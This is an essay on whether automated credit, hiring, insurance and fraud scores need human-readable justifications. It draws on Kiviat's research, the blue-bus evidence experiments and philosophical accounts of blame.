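# Whether automated scores in high-stakes decisions need human-readable justifications

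## What is a score, and what would it mean to justify one?

Automated scoring uses a formula or a statistical model to condense a person's record into one number, which is then used to help make a decision about that person. Banks score loan applicants, landlords score prospective tenants, and employers score job candidates. In criminal justice, predictions of reoffending inform sentencing, security classification and parole. People disagree about whether such a number is enough on its own, or whether the organisation using it should also be able to say in ordinary words why it treats someone as it does. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because writers on the subject use "explanation", "reason" and "justification" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Two people who both demand an explanation for a refused loan may want different things.

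### From a record to a number

A score is a number that ranks a person or estimates how likely that person is to do something, such as default on a loan (fail to repay it as agreed). To build a credit score, analysts start with the files of past borrowers, some of whom defaulted. They fit a formula to those files, often by logistic regression, a method that gives each entry in a file a weight, adds up the weighted entries and converts the total into a probability. They then usually convert the probability to a points scale, on which a higher score means a lower risk of default. When a new applicant applies for a loan, software takes the same entries from her file and calculates her score the same way, using the same weights.

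The German credit bureau SCHUFA publishes how it calculates one such score. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. For payment defaults, SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no default on file and 100 to someone who had a default and settled it. SCHUFA bases the points on a comparison with other people, assigning each person to statistical groups whose members had similar data in the past.

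Every score built on past records depends on that comparison. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a car insurer who quotes a high price to the owner of a bright red sports car because such cars have more accidents, though she may be a superb driver. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer calls this a "statistically sound but nonuniversal" generalisation, meaning that it holds for the group but not for every driver in it. The insurer could put a recording device in her car and learn how she brakes, but to predict anything it would still have to compare her braking with that of other drivers. More data narrows the group she is compared with but never reduces it to one person.

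A benefits agency may instead write its eligibility rules by hand and have programmers turn them into software, and a school may train a model to reproduce the marks its teachers used to give. Credit scoring is an example of what the chapter calls predictive optimisation, in which the rule comes from the data. Officials who write a rule by hand debate which facts should count and how much. With a predictive score, they mostly debate the target, meaning the outcome that the model predicts, and the weights then come from the data. Choosing the target still requires judgment. Police forces that want to predict crime often predict arrests, because arrests are what they have on record.

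### From a number to a decision

A score settles nothing until somebody picks a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes, for example from refusal to approval. Suppose a lender earns 500 euros on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 4,500 on every default. Nine gains cover one loss, so the lender breaks even when one loan in ten defaults; in general the break-even rate is the gain divided by the sum of gain and loss. If one in ten past borrowers with a score of 65 defaulted, then 65 is a sensible cut-off for this lender. A competitor who earns 1,000 euros on a good loan can live with a default rate of about 18 percent and will set its cut-off lower, using exactly the same scores. (The figures are invented, and real lenders have more to consider than this.)

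The decision-maker, the person or organisation that acts on the score, sets the cut-off and has considerable discretion over it. Fannie Mae, the American company that buys home loans from lenders, used to require a minimum credit score of 620 from a single borrower in its automated underwriting system, according to the law firm Orrick's notice *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). In mid-November 2025 the company replaced that minimum with a risk threshold from its own models. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* says that the old minimum decided only who could enter the risk assessment and played no part in the assessment itself, and that the company expected a negligible effect on the number of approvals. Still, a single borrower with a score of 619 could not enter the assessment in October but could in December with the same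 file.

Some lenders use several cut-offs and change the loan terms at each one. The data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021) describes scores that affect how much a person can borrow and on what terms, so that a lower score means a more expensive loan instead of a refusal.

Whether a decision is high-stakes depends on how much it affects the person scored. The textbook chapter counts decisions as high-stakes if they affect people's life chances, as decisions about credit, jobs and university places do. It contrasts these with software that detects stolen credit cards. A false alarm from that software is annoying, but US law caps the cardholder's liability at 50 dollars under certain conditions, and the bank bears most of the cost of errors.

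Companies can use the same score for both small and large decisions. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, notes that companies routinely check people's creditworthiness when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract. Missing out on one phone contract matters little, but as more companies rely on the same score, a refused applicant gains less by trying elsewhere. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, and it intends its new score to replace separate ones for banking, telecommunications and retail. It reports that about a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores now use the new one, and it expects about half to do so by the end of 2026.

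### One refusal, three things a letter might contain

Suppose an applicant named Ruth asks her bank for a loan. Her score is 61 out of 100, and the bank's cut-off is 65. Her file shows three missed payments, which lowered her score. She missed all three during a stay in hospital. The bank refuses her, perhaps with a letter that reads only, "Your score is 61. We require 65." Ruth would then know that she failed and by how much. She might reasonably want to know more, and she could mean three different things by that.

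She might want an explanation, an account of how or why the system produced her score. "Three missed payments in the spring lowered your score" would be one. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes a test for the content: an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced or determined the output. In Ruth's case that means being able to tell whether she would have reached 65 without the missed payments, or why a neighbour with a similar file got the loan. (The same paper also remarks that by an explanation for a decision people generally mean "the reasons or justifications" for it, which is just the looseness that causes trouble.)

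Or she might want a justification, a reason why it is right to treat her this way because of the score. The bank could write: "People who have recently missed payments default more often than others. We are lending our savers' money, and we hold every applicant to the same standard." Ruth may find this weak, but it tries to defend the use of the entries rather than just naming them. A full justification would have to cover more than the entries. According to the textbook chapter, when decisions have serious consequences, decision-makers should show how the prediction target relates to goals that everyone affected can accept, check the accuracy of the system in use, and give people some way to get a different result.

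The third thing is a narrative, an account of events in a person's life that gives their order, circumstances and motives. An example is "You went into hospital in March, your post lay unopened, and you paid all three instalments within two weeks of coming home." Scoring systems have trouble with narratives because they take in only what fits a predefined field. The chapter describes an American system for deciding which ill people should get a publicly funded carer. It had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for an amputee who had no feet. The entry was correct but left out the amputation, just as "three missed payments" is true of Ruth but leaves out why she missed them.

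Each of these can occur without the others. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a model in which being 55 years old contributed 40 percent towards a rejection, and of an applicant who learns that he would have got the credit at 50 or younger. That explanation is clear and may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the refusal was fair, and the applicant might well use it in court as evidence that it was unfair.

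Some of the complaints that vzbv collected between March and May 2026 show a similar difference between explanation and justification. SCHUFA had published its criteria, and people could see that a recent move or a change of bank lowered their scores. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one of them asked. That person had at least an outline of the explanation and wanted the justification. vzbv chose especially striking cases and says that they allow no conclusion about how common such complaints are. Other people in the same collection complained that they lacked an explanation, because SCHUFA had given them only general remarks when they asked how it arrived at their score.

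The bank could just as easily justify its decision without explaining it, by sending Ruth its default statistics and a page on responsible lending but not telling her which of her entries lowered her score. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) allows for this by defining a justification as saying why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. A letter that recounted Ruth's illness with great sympathy and then refused her would be a narrative, but neither an explanation nor a justification.

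Not everyone separates explanation from justification this way. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Malgieri, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. The decision-maker names the main factors, then adds why the decision was right and just. This view has some merit, since a bank can hardly defend counting the missed payments against Ruth if it doesn't know whether they counted. But that shows only what a good justification needs. A bank can still offer a poor one, and keeping the two terms separate lets us say what is wrong with it.

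Górski borrows an older version of this distinction from lawyers, who separate what actually led a judge to a decision, including mood and prejudice, from the grounds the judge sets out in the judgment. Nobody expects the judgment to describe what happened in the judge's brain. Górski adds that a Polish court relying on an expert witness cannot justify its ruling merely by noting that the expert said so, and he thinks a bank that buys a score from an agency is in the same position. That last step is a claim about what banks ought to do, and one can reject it while accepting the distinction.

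### Fault and answerability

Ruth's story might bear on the decision to refuse her in two ways. The missed payments may be a poor guide to how she will pay from now on, or she may not deserve to have them held against her. A bank could reject the first point and accept the second if, for instance, it feared that her illness would return and cut her income, making her a bad risk through no fault of her own.

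So a low score leaves open one question about responsibility, which is whether the person scored is at fault for what is on the record. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, points out that scores for the risk of reoffending can rise because of parental neglect or experiences of domestic violence, which other people inflicted on the person scored. The record is also sometimes wrong. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed accounting software. The software produced no scores, but anyone who infers misconduct from a number can make the same mistake.

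A separate question is who has to defend the decision, correct it if it was wrong, and take the blame if it was indefensible. In Ruth's case the candidates include the loan officer who signed the letter, the manager who set the cut-off at 65, the bank as a whole and whoever built the score. According to the textbook chapter, which draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, software tends to spread accountability until no one seems to have made the decision.

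Whether Ruth was to blame and whether the bank acted properly are separate questions, but an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. "Her payment record ruled her out" sounds like a finding about Ruth and also leaves out the bank's part in the decision, as if she had refused herself. If Ruth had skipped the payments to go on holiday, somebody at the bank would still have to answer for the cut-off and for the accuracy of her file. And if she was blameless, the bank was not necessarily wrong to turn her down, since lenders routinely refuse blameless people whose income is too low.

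### Who would read the reasons

People other than Ruth might also want reasons. There are four kinds of reader, and each would use the reasons differently.

The decision-maker reads the justification before the decision is final. To decide whether to follow the score, a loan officer reviewing Ruth's file would want to know what lowered it and whether it leaves out anything relevant, such as the hospital stay.

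The person scored reads the justification after the decision. Ruth could then look for an error in her file, contest the decision, pay off a debt and apply again, or conclude that there is no point and go elsewhere. She needs to know which entries mattered in her own case. The average importance of each factor across all applicants could mislead her because, as Górski notes, a model may give income half the weight in general while someone's credit history decides the particular case.

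A reviewer or a court checks whether the decision was lawful and followed the bank's own rules, and may have to overturn it. Some laws require lenders to supply material for this review. Reviewers need material they can use, and technical output is often unsuitable. Górski reports that when software highlighted the passages in a text most relevant to a model's result, lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighted texts because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

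The public is interested in the scoring practice as a whole, not in Ruth's three payments. Voters, journalists and consumer groups want to know what the score predicts, which facts count towards it, how often it is wrong and who set the cut-off, so they can decide whether to put up with the practice or press for a change in the rules.

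## What do people do with financial data that comes without a story?

Ruth's credit file shows three missed payments but has no place to record the hospital stay. Early credit files held more personal detail. According to the sociologist Barbara Kiviat's *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019), agents of the first American credit bureaus in the late nineteenth century asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling. Department stores employed credit managers, who interviewed applicants and noted how they dressed. From the 1930s some firms instead awarded points for occupation, income, race and neighbourhood. When the bureaus moved their records onto computers, they reduced a late payment to a code for 30, 60 or 90 days behind. Harry Jordan, who ran a Californian bureau, told Congress in 1968 that his company had no use for "qualitative opinion".

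The bureaus had good reasons to drop the stories. A code means the same thing to every lender, an agent who collects gossip may be prejudiced, and analysts can only fit a formula to entries recorded in the same format. The American government also presented scoring as a way to make decisions consistently and without human prejudice.

In a study summarised by Kiviat, Moulton (2007) found that lenders at banks, credit unions and community development organisations often tried to get the story behind a score, especially a middling or low one. They also judged applicants' character by whether they were punctual and polite. "Bad numbers," Moulton wrote, "do not look as 'risky' when they are attached to 'good people'." Kiviat also cites her own interviews with employers and a survey of more than 1,000 hiring professionals that she published with Rourke O'Brien in 2018.

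### Employers reading credit reports

About half of American employers consider credit history when they hire, largely on the theory that someone who doesn't pay debts is irresponsible and therefore a risk around money. In *The art of deciding with data*, Kiviat (2019) interviewed 57 hiring professionals to learn how they use this history to make decisions. They see a credit report but no credit score. According to HuffPost, the report includes bankruptcies, mortgages, student loans, car payments, debts sent to collection agencies, and credit card balances and limits.

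Kiviat (2017) notes in *An inside view of credit checks in hiring* that there is no good evidence about how the contents of a credit report relate to behaviour at work. Employers therefore have no way to look up what a report predicts, whereas lenders have statistics that connect past missed payments with later defaults.

So each employer first has to decide what matters, and Kiviat's interviewees disagreed. Some counted the accounts in collection, and others added up the overdue debt. In her Scholars Strategy Network policy brief, *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions*, interviewees named other things that might lead them to reject a candidate, including overdue child support, several unpaid mobile phone bills, and old addresses that didn't match the CV. Some employers set a rule, such as rejecting anyone with more than three accounts in collection. Most of the hiring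 professionals had no such rule, and many who did made exceptions.

They made exceptions because nearly all of them could think of a case in which defaulting was forgivable. But they had trouble telling whether a particular report reflected such a case. They first tried to infer events from the entries. For example, a cluster of hospital debts followed by unpaid card bills might suggest an illness. Often they then phoned the candidate and asked what had happened.

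Kiviat told HuffPost that hiring professionals wanted to learn whether a person had failed to repay because of something about that person or because of something beyond anyone's control. Most were open to hiring people whose bad credit came from job loss, divorce or medical problems. But candidates had to know to mention the cause while applying, and they had to sound suitably repentant. Some lost the job because the hiring professional found their account insincere. It is strange to expect someone like Ruth to sound sorry for having been ill.

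Kiviat calls the process "moral storytelling". It restores some of the meaning that the bureaus removed, but that meaning varies from person to person. One woman saw an unpaid card from the electronics chain Best Buy as a sign of frivolous spending. A man thought the same debt might be understandable, since electronics break and nobody likes paying for a faulty product. Several interviewees admitted being more sympathetic to people with student loans like their own or their children's. A headhunter recalled approving two candidates whose credit problems stemmed from a divorce and a mistaken foreclosure, but a wealthy superior rejected both. The headhunter thought the superior did not understand how hard it can be to keep one's credit in order.

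Even a sympathetic hiring manager may not be free to act on a candidate's explanation. Employers also run credit checks to show regulators, investors and business partners that they hired carefully, and someone may later inspect the paperwork. One interviewee's company overlooked medical debt, but only if the report labelled it as medical. It turned away a man who had paid his medical bills by credit card and then fallen behind on the card. The policy was meant to excuse debts like his, but the report didn't label his debt as medical. Candidates who report an error in their file can face a similar obstacle. Some employers demand a letter from the lender or a corrected report, which can take months to get, and they rarely hold the job open that long.

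### Who gains from being heard

Kiviat infers that candidates do better when their lives resemble the hiring professional's. Since class, race and gender shape people's experiences, she expects the process to reproduce existing disadvantage. Candidates presumably also do better if they talk easily about private misfortune or guess that the employer would like to hear about it.

Whether letting applicants explain their bad credit helps or harms them overall depends on what the employer would do otherwise. If the employer would reject everyone with three accounts in collection, hearing their explanations can only help them, though it will help some more than others. But if the employer would never have checked credit, everyone with a bad report is worse off. Even those whose explanations are accepted have had to disclose something private, such as a divorce, to get a job that others got without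 doing so.

Several American states have tried the second option by restricting credit checks in hiring, with mixed results. Ballance, Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* found that such bans raised employment among residents of the areas with the lowest average credit scores. Bartik and Nelson, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, found that the bans lowered the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7 to 15 percent. Both findings can be true because they concern different groups. One possible reason for the second is that a ban also hides good reports, so a Black applicant with a clean record may be unable to show it to an employer who would otherwise assume it was bad. Neither finding isolates the effect of the phone calls and the stories.

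Kiviat interviewed employers about what they do but did not watch them do it, and they may more readily recall the cases they considered carefully than those in which they skimmed a report. She did not observe the candidates either, so her conclusion about whose stories succeed rests on the employers' accounts. She cites a trade group's figure that 80 percent of employers who use credit reports sometimes hire people with bad credit. That fits her account, but some of those employers may not have cared much about the report.

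Without a tested link between credit and job performance, nobody can say whether the storytelling picks better workers. It might identify unreliable ones, or it might reward charm. The missing link also leaves it unclear why the employers wanted stories. Perhaps they relied on them because they had no number they could trust, in which case a score with proven predictive power should end the demand.

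### When the prediction works

American car insurers use credit scores to predict which drivers will file claims. They have statistics to support the practice, but it has been in dispute for some thirty years. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines policymakers' arguments with the industry over it.

The insurers' main argument was that the scores predict claims, and it has some force. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so if they ignore something that predicts claims, drivers who rarely claim subsidize those who claim often. Companies in other industries make the same argument. An American Express spokesperson said "it's purely math" when the press attacked the company for setting card limits partly by where people shopped.

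Policymakers needed two further things before they accepted the scores as fair, according to the summary of the earlier study in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021). They wanted a causal explanation they found acceptable for why people with low credit scores file more claims. They also wanted to know that the scores did not lump together people who had behaved irresponsibly and people who had bad credit through no fault of their own.

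The reason a score predicts insurance claims matters, even if the prediction is accurate whatever the reason. In an invented example, a thousand drivers with high scores file 50 claims in a year, and a thousand with low scores file 80. One possible explanation is that careless people forget both to pay their bills and to check their mirrors. In that case, the low-score group has 80 accidents, the high-score group has 50, and everyone claims for every accident.

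A second explanation is income. In this account, both groups drive equally well and have 80 accidents each. Drivers with low scores tend to have little money, so they claim for all 80. Drivers with high scores pay for 30 of the smaller repairs themselves and claim for the other 50. The insurer receives the same claims as in the first account, and the score predicts them just as well. An analyst could tell the two accounts apart by counting accidents as well as claims, but not from the correlation between scores and claims alone.

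Whether the higher premium seems fair depends on what explains the correlation. If the explanation is carelessness, drivers pay more for being careless, and few people mind that. If it is income, the insurer charges people more because they can't afford to repair a bumper. A defender of the insurers can reply that the claims cost the same in both cases and somebody has to pay for them. This is a serious reply, but it no longer depends on anyone having driven badly. It depends on the view that people should pay for their own risk even when that risk comes from being poor. Someone could consistently hold that view, but the statistics do not establish it.

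Policymakers' worry about lumping people together still applies even if low scores reflect carelessness on average, because some careful people have low scores for other reasons. Policymakers responded by trying to write exceptions into insurance regulation. The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes provisions for "extraordinary life circumstances", which would spare a driver the penalty for a poor score caused by, for example, the death of a spouse or child.

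Such an exception keeps the score but lets a person's story override it. It can protect people even when the score is accurate. A widower whose score collapsed after his spouse died may well file more claims than average for a while, but the exception would still protect him because its drafters thought it wrong to charge him for his bereavement. It also brings back a problem from the hiring interviews, because somebody has to decide which misfortunes count. A driver whose misfortune isn't on the list, or who can't document it, pays the full premium.

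According to The Society Pages' summary, policymakers objected to the predictions when the results clashed with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the predictions were mysterious or confusing. Publishing the formula would therefore have done little to win them over, just as publishing SCHUFA's criteria did not satisfy the person who asked what a flat had to do with finances.

The insurers seem to have understood this. Kiviat reports that when the statistics failed to persuade everyone, industry representatives repeatedly gave the carelessness account, saying that credit scores predict claims because they signal personal responsibility. Companies have so far averted major regulation of such uses of credit scores.

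We should be cautious about how much a causal account achieves, because people can invent one for almost any correlation, and it may satisfy an audience without being true. In her history of scoring, Kiviat mentions the suggestion that someone who cancels a prepaid mobile phone may be trying to disappear, but the same person may have found a cheaper contract. Regulators who demand a reason for each correlation also need evidence for that reason, or they will reward whoever tells the most agreeable story.

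Kiviat's evidence here comes from policy debate, where legislators want to please voters and insurers are trying to persuade those legislators. Their arguments show what each side thought would sound acceptable, which may differ from their private reasons. She planned to add interviews with insurance executives and regulators in a later project on the same dispute, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Barbara Kiviat* page.

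### What the public thinks a company may use

Policymakers and hiring professionals are not typical of the people companies score, so for her 2021 study Kiviat had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,095 American adults, weighted to represent the population. Each respondent read about a car insurer that wanted to predict claims and a lender that wanted to predict late repayment. Each company would charge more to people it expected to be costly, or turn them away. Respondents then rated 16 types of data for each company on a five-point scale from very unfair to very fair.

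Respondents were all told that the companies had found each type of data to be predictive through statistical analysis. Their fairness ratings still varied enormously from one type to the next, whereas they should have been uniformly high if prediction were enough. About three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for a car insurer to use accident history, and about as many thought it unfair to use a record of grocery purchases.

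People's judgments of fairness depended as much on the purpose as on the data. Seventy-five percent thought it was fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33 percent thought it was fair for a lender. Credit reports and scores showed the opposite pattern, with 68 percent approving of their use by lenders and 36 percent approving of their use by car insurers. Most of the public therefore did not accept the insurers' position in the thirty-year dispute, even after reading that the scores predict claims.

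People rated data about web browsing, social media activity and grocery shopping at the bottom, next to race and sex, even though the first three are conduct. Whether data describes conduct or a trait people can't change therefore doesn't fully explain which data they approved of.

Kiviat also asked respondents to explain some of their answers in their own words. Those who thought a use of data was fair mostly said that the data was related to what the company wanted to predict. A few referred to the statistics they had just read, but far more offered a reason of their own. Some reasoned from similar situations, like the respondent who thought that people who don't pay other bills on time probably won't repay a loan. Others reasoned from character and gave a member of the public's version of the carelessness account, writing that a person who is responsible with credit will be responsible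 at the wheel.

Appeals to character can justify much more than appeals to similar situations. Paying the electricity bill resembles repaying a loan, so people need no theory of personality to connect the two. Frequently moving house doesn't resemble repaying a loan, so respondents who wanted to defend using data about it had to describe frequent movers as unstable. They could then have used the same description to justify charging those people more for almost anything.

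Respondents who objected sometimes said the data were irrelevant, but more often they complained that people in very different circumstances could have the same entry. Every respondent had to explain their answer about the number of addresses a person had lived at in five years. Opinion on lenders using this number was almost evenly split, with 36 percent calling it fair and 37 percent unfair. Objectors pointed out that people move because of an eviction, but also for a better job, a college place or a military transfer. One respondent wrote about driving at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

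Respondents objected to groups that mixed people who deserved different treatment. Kiviat thinks it goes too far to read these answers as a rejection of all judgment by group averages, which would rule out every score, since every score compares a person with others. Her figures on driving data support her. Half of the respondents thought it fair for an insurer to use a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30 percent approved of one that records when a person drives. Both devices put drivers into groups, but respondents easily thought of innocent reasons for being on the road at three in the morning and seldom thought of any for habitually slamming on the brakes.

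The survey has weak points. Respondents gave opinions about imaginary companies and had no money at stake. They weren't told who would pay more or whether customers had agreed to hand over the data, and either fact might have changed their answers. Kiviat suspects that the survey made people more approving than they would otherwise be, because it presented the predictions as accurate and gave the companies familiar aims. The questions also covered only whether companies should use certain data, so the answers don't show whether someone who calls the use of past addresses unfair wants the lender to listen to her reasons for moving or to stop counting addresses.

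A third remedy is to collect more data. An insurer that knew why people were driving at night could group nurses on the late shift separately from people driving home from bars, without asking any of them to explain. But to find this out automatically, it would probably have to record where they drive, and only about 30 percent of respondents thought that was fair either.

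## Can a number show that someone is to blame?

A loan officer who reads "three missed payments" in Ruth's file can easily pass from "she is a poor risk" to "she is irresponsible". Some of the employers and insurers in Kiviat's studies made that step openly. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Whether someone is to blame depends on what the person did, why, and whether he or she could have done otherwise.
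2. A score comes from comparing the person with other people, and it contains none of these facts.
3. A number that contains none of the facts on which blame depends cannot show by itself that anyone is to blame.

If all three premises are true, a score alone cannot justify blaming someone. Scores may still be accurate, and the bank may still be entitled to refuse Ruth.

### What blame depends on

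Criminal law is broadly consistent with the first premise. Geddes (2022) gives the example of perjury in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, but one who makes the same false statement by mistake does not. The law also excuses people who acted under coercion, because they made no genuine choice.

Geddes writes that in pre-modern trials the local community supplied evidence of the accused's standing and reputation, and nobody inquired into the accused's state of mind. So the premise describes a modern idea of blame. Someone who prefers the older idea and holds people responsible for their characters would still need to show that a low score reveals a bad character, and Ruth's low score resulted from an illness.

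We blame people even for things they never intended. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school didn't decide to leave her there, but whether we blame him depends on whether he forgot because he was drunk or because a car had knocked him down.

The most disputed part of the premise is "could have done otherwise". In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something of his own accord, unaware that someone would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man could not have avoided doing it, yet many philosophers think he is to blame because nobody forced him. If they are right, the premise must drop its last clause, but the argument still holds because the man's blame depends on why he acted.

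### What a score leaves out

The second premise is true of Ruth's score of 61 but less obviously true of the file behind it. The file records three missed payments, which are things she did or failed to do. A defender of scoring could say that nobody should read the score without the file.

A score of 61 could belong to an applicant who has missed payments or to one with a short credit history who has never missed any, so the loan officer can't tell from the score alone whether there is any conduct to ask about. The applicant's file lists the payments but not the reasons any were missed.

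Adding a field for hospital stays would give the model a fact that matters to blame, but the model would use it only to predict repayment. Suppose that among past borrowers with three missed payments, 12 percent of those with no hospital stay later defaulted, and 18 percent of those with one did. A model fitted to these records would lower Ruth's score because she had been in hospital, so her excuse would count against her. If the figures were reversed, the stay would raise her score, but only because it predicted repayment, not because it excused her.

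Blame also concerns what people have already done, whereas a credit score estimates what they will do. An applicant with a 90 percent chance of defaulting next year can't be blamed now for a default that hasn't happened.

### Equal treatment and desert

In *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases*, which she discussed for SAGE Sociology (2023), Kiviat offers a theory of why this information goes missing and how its absence affects moral argument. She starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1970s distinction between comparative justice, which means being treated rightly in relation to others, and noncomparative justice, which means being given one's due regardless of how others fare.

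Suppose two men with similar records commit the same kind of burglary, and one gets two years in prison while the other gets four. That looks like a comparative injustice, which nobody could detect by studying only one of the men. If a court convicts an innocent woman, the injustice is noncomparative because it doesn't depend on what happened to anyone else. Convicting more innocent people would not make her treatment fairer. In Kiviat's example, judges who sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years would be treating them all equally but arguably treating each of them unjustly.

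Scoring requires what Kiviat calls cases, in which each person is represented as a fixed list of attributes that can be compared with other people's, like a row in a spreadsheet. Because every row has the same columns, an analyst can quickly check whether a lender refuses women more often than men. The same format makes it hard to judge desert, which is what a person ought to receive given the moral quality of their actions. Two students who both fall under "all answers correct" may deserve different marks if one of them stole the answer key, and a teacher needs a narrative of what each student did to find that out.

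Kiviat borrows the word "affordance" from psychology and design, where it means a feature that makes one use of a thing easier than others. A chair affords sitting, though people also stand on chairs. Similarly, a table of cases makes it easy to compare them, morally as well as statistically. She does not claim that a spreadsheet makes anyone forget about what people deserve.

Her evidence comes from two groups who argue about fair algorithms. Computer scientists, who work with people as cases, have produced many definitions of fairness, including 20 prominent ones found by a survey she cites. On her reading, all the definitions compare how one person or group fares with how another does, and none would count the ten-year sentence for jaywalking as unfair. Policymakers, who are freer to look beyond the data, also make comparisons but often tell stories. Legislators complained, for instance,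 that insurers charged more to pensioners whose low scores came from decades of prudently avoiding debt.

This contrast supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because the two groups differ in more than the format of their data. American law forbids several kinds of unequal treatment, so researchers who want to help companies comply have a reason to measure inequality regardless of format. Legislators have a reason to use stories because their voters like them. Kiviat says only that the format is an important part of the explanation.

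The kind of justice claim also doesn't strictly determine whether it needs a number or a story. Some noncomparative claims need hardly any story. If a right belongs to everyone born in a country, a single entry settles who has it. And some comparative claims need history to establish which comparisons to make. Kiviat points out that Americans test credit scores for differences by race because of what powerful institutions did to Black Americans over hundreds of years, which no column in the table records.

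### When the number is about guilt itself

A fraud score is a harder case for the argument. If a benefits agency trains a model on claims that investigators later proved to be deliberately false, the score estimates whether a claimant has knowingly lied, which is something people blame one another for. The score still comes from comparing the claimant's case with others, but it now predicts something relevant to blame. The remaining question is whether a high probability of guilt is enough to justify blaming the claimant.

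Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this question for decades, often using examples about buses. In the version in Oxford University Press' *When probability is not enough*, a bus forces a driver to swerve into a parked car, and he cannot make out the company's logo. He later learns that one company owned 90 percent of the buses in the area that day. Many people hesitate to make that company pay, even though 90 percent seems well above the usual standard in a civil case, where the claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

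The psychologist Gary Wells measured this hesitation in experiments published in 1992. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by a Mrs Prob, who was walking her dog when a bus swerved and killed it. She was colour-blind and could not tell whether the bus was blue or grey. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road, and she sued the Blue Bus Company.

Some participants learned that blue buses made up 80 percent of the traffic. Others heard from a weighing-station attendant who had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident. According to *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010), the defence then showed that his entries were right 80 percent of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80 percent, but only about 8 percent of those given the traffic figures found the bus company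 liable, compared with about 67 percent of those who heard from the attendant.

Verdicts also differed when a witness presented the evidence in both cases, so greater trust in witnesses than in figures does not seem to explain the difference alone. *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) summarises two versions that Wells ran in which the same sort of official testified about tyre tracks. In one, the tracks matched 80 percent of the blue buses and 20 percent of the grey ones. In the other, the official had used a matching method that was correct 80 percent of the time, and said he believed a blue bus had killed the dog. Participants again gave similar probabilities, close to 80 percent, but fewer than 20 percent ruled against the company in the first version and nearly 70 percent did in the second.

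All the participants had the same instruction, to rule for the side favoured by the preponderance of the evidence, but at about the same probability, the majority's verdict depended on the kind of evidence. So people do not simply convert a probability into a verdict once it passes some threshold.

### Two defences of the hesitation

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a reason for it in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She held that evidence against a particular defendant should have a suitable causal connection with what the defendant is accused of doing. If a blue bus went past the weighing station, that helps explain why the attendant wrote "blue". The share of blue buses on the road has no such connection with the accident, because it would have been 80 percent whichever bus hit the dog.

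Lara Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) addresses blame more directly. Philosophers dispute how belief relates to credence, their term for a degree of confidence. Buchak imagines that someone stole your phone from a room containing only a man and a woman. You know nothing else about them except that men steal phones, say, ten times as often as women. You should then be about 91 percent confident (ten chances in eleven) that the man took it. But it would be wrong to blame him, and this seems to be because you aren't justified in believing that he did it. If you had seen him slip the phone into his bag, you could believe it, even though you are sometimes mistaken about what you see.

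Buchak also notes that blame doesn't rise and fall with confidence. Someone who believes that the man stole the phone doesn't blame him any less because they are only 91 percent confident. If she is right, even a very high fraud score can't settle who is to blame, because it supplies confidence and blame requires belief. The agency may still use a high score to decide whose claim to investigate, and the investigation may find evidence that supports a belief.

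Unlike the owner of a phone, a court has to decide one way or the other. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) doubts that arguments about what we can know straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. It cites David Enoch and Talia Fisher, who think courts should care more about getting the facts right than about knowledge. One could accept Buchak's account of private blame and still think the bus company should pay.

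Wells's results do not decide between these views. His mock jurors considered whether a company was liable for a dog's death, and making a company pay compensation is much milder than blaming a person. The jurors may also have been reluctant to find the company liable because they could easily imagine that someone else did it, and a principle about blame should not depend on that. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) followed up the experiments and found some support for this explanation. Making the grey bus easier to imagine could change the verdicts even when the reported probability stayed the same.

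The same study tested whether people want a human to draw the conclusion. According to Tripp, participants were as willing to accept a computer program's conclusion as a human witness's. They resisted a bare percentage but accepted a program's conclusion about which company was responsible, which suggests that people may not instinctively refuse to blame someone on the basis of a machine's output. An agency that replaces "80 percent" with "probable fraud" on a caseworker's screen might therefore remove the caseworker's hesitation without adding any evidence. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not test such labels.

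### Is all evidence general?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Schauer argues that the contrast between statistical and individual evidence is largely an illusion, because evidence about an individual also rests on generalisations. We trust an eyewitness because people with decent eyesight are usually right at that distance and in that light. In the bus case the generalisation is explicit, since the attendant's 80 percent figure is a statistic about his earlier entries.

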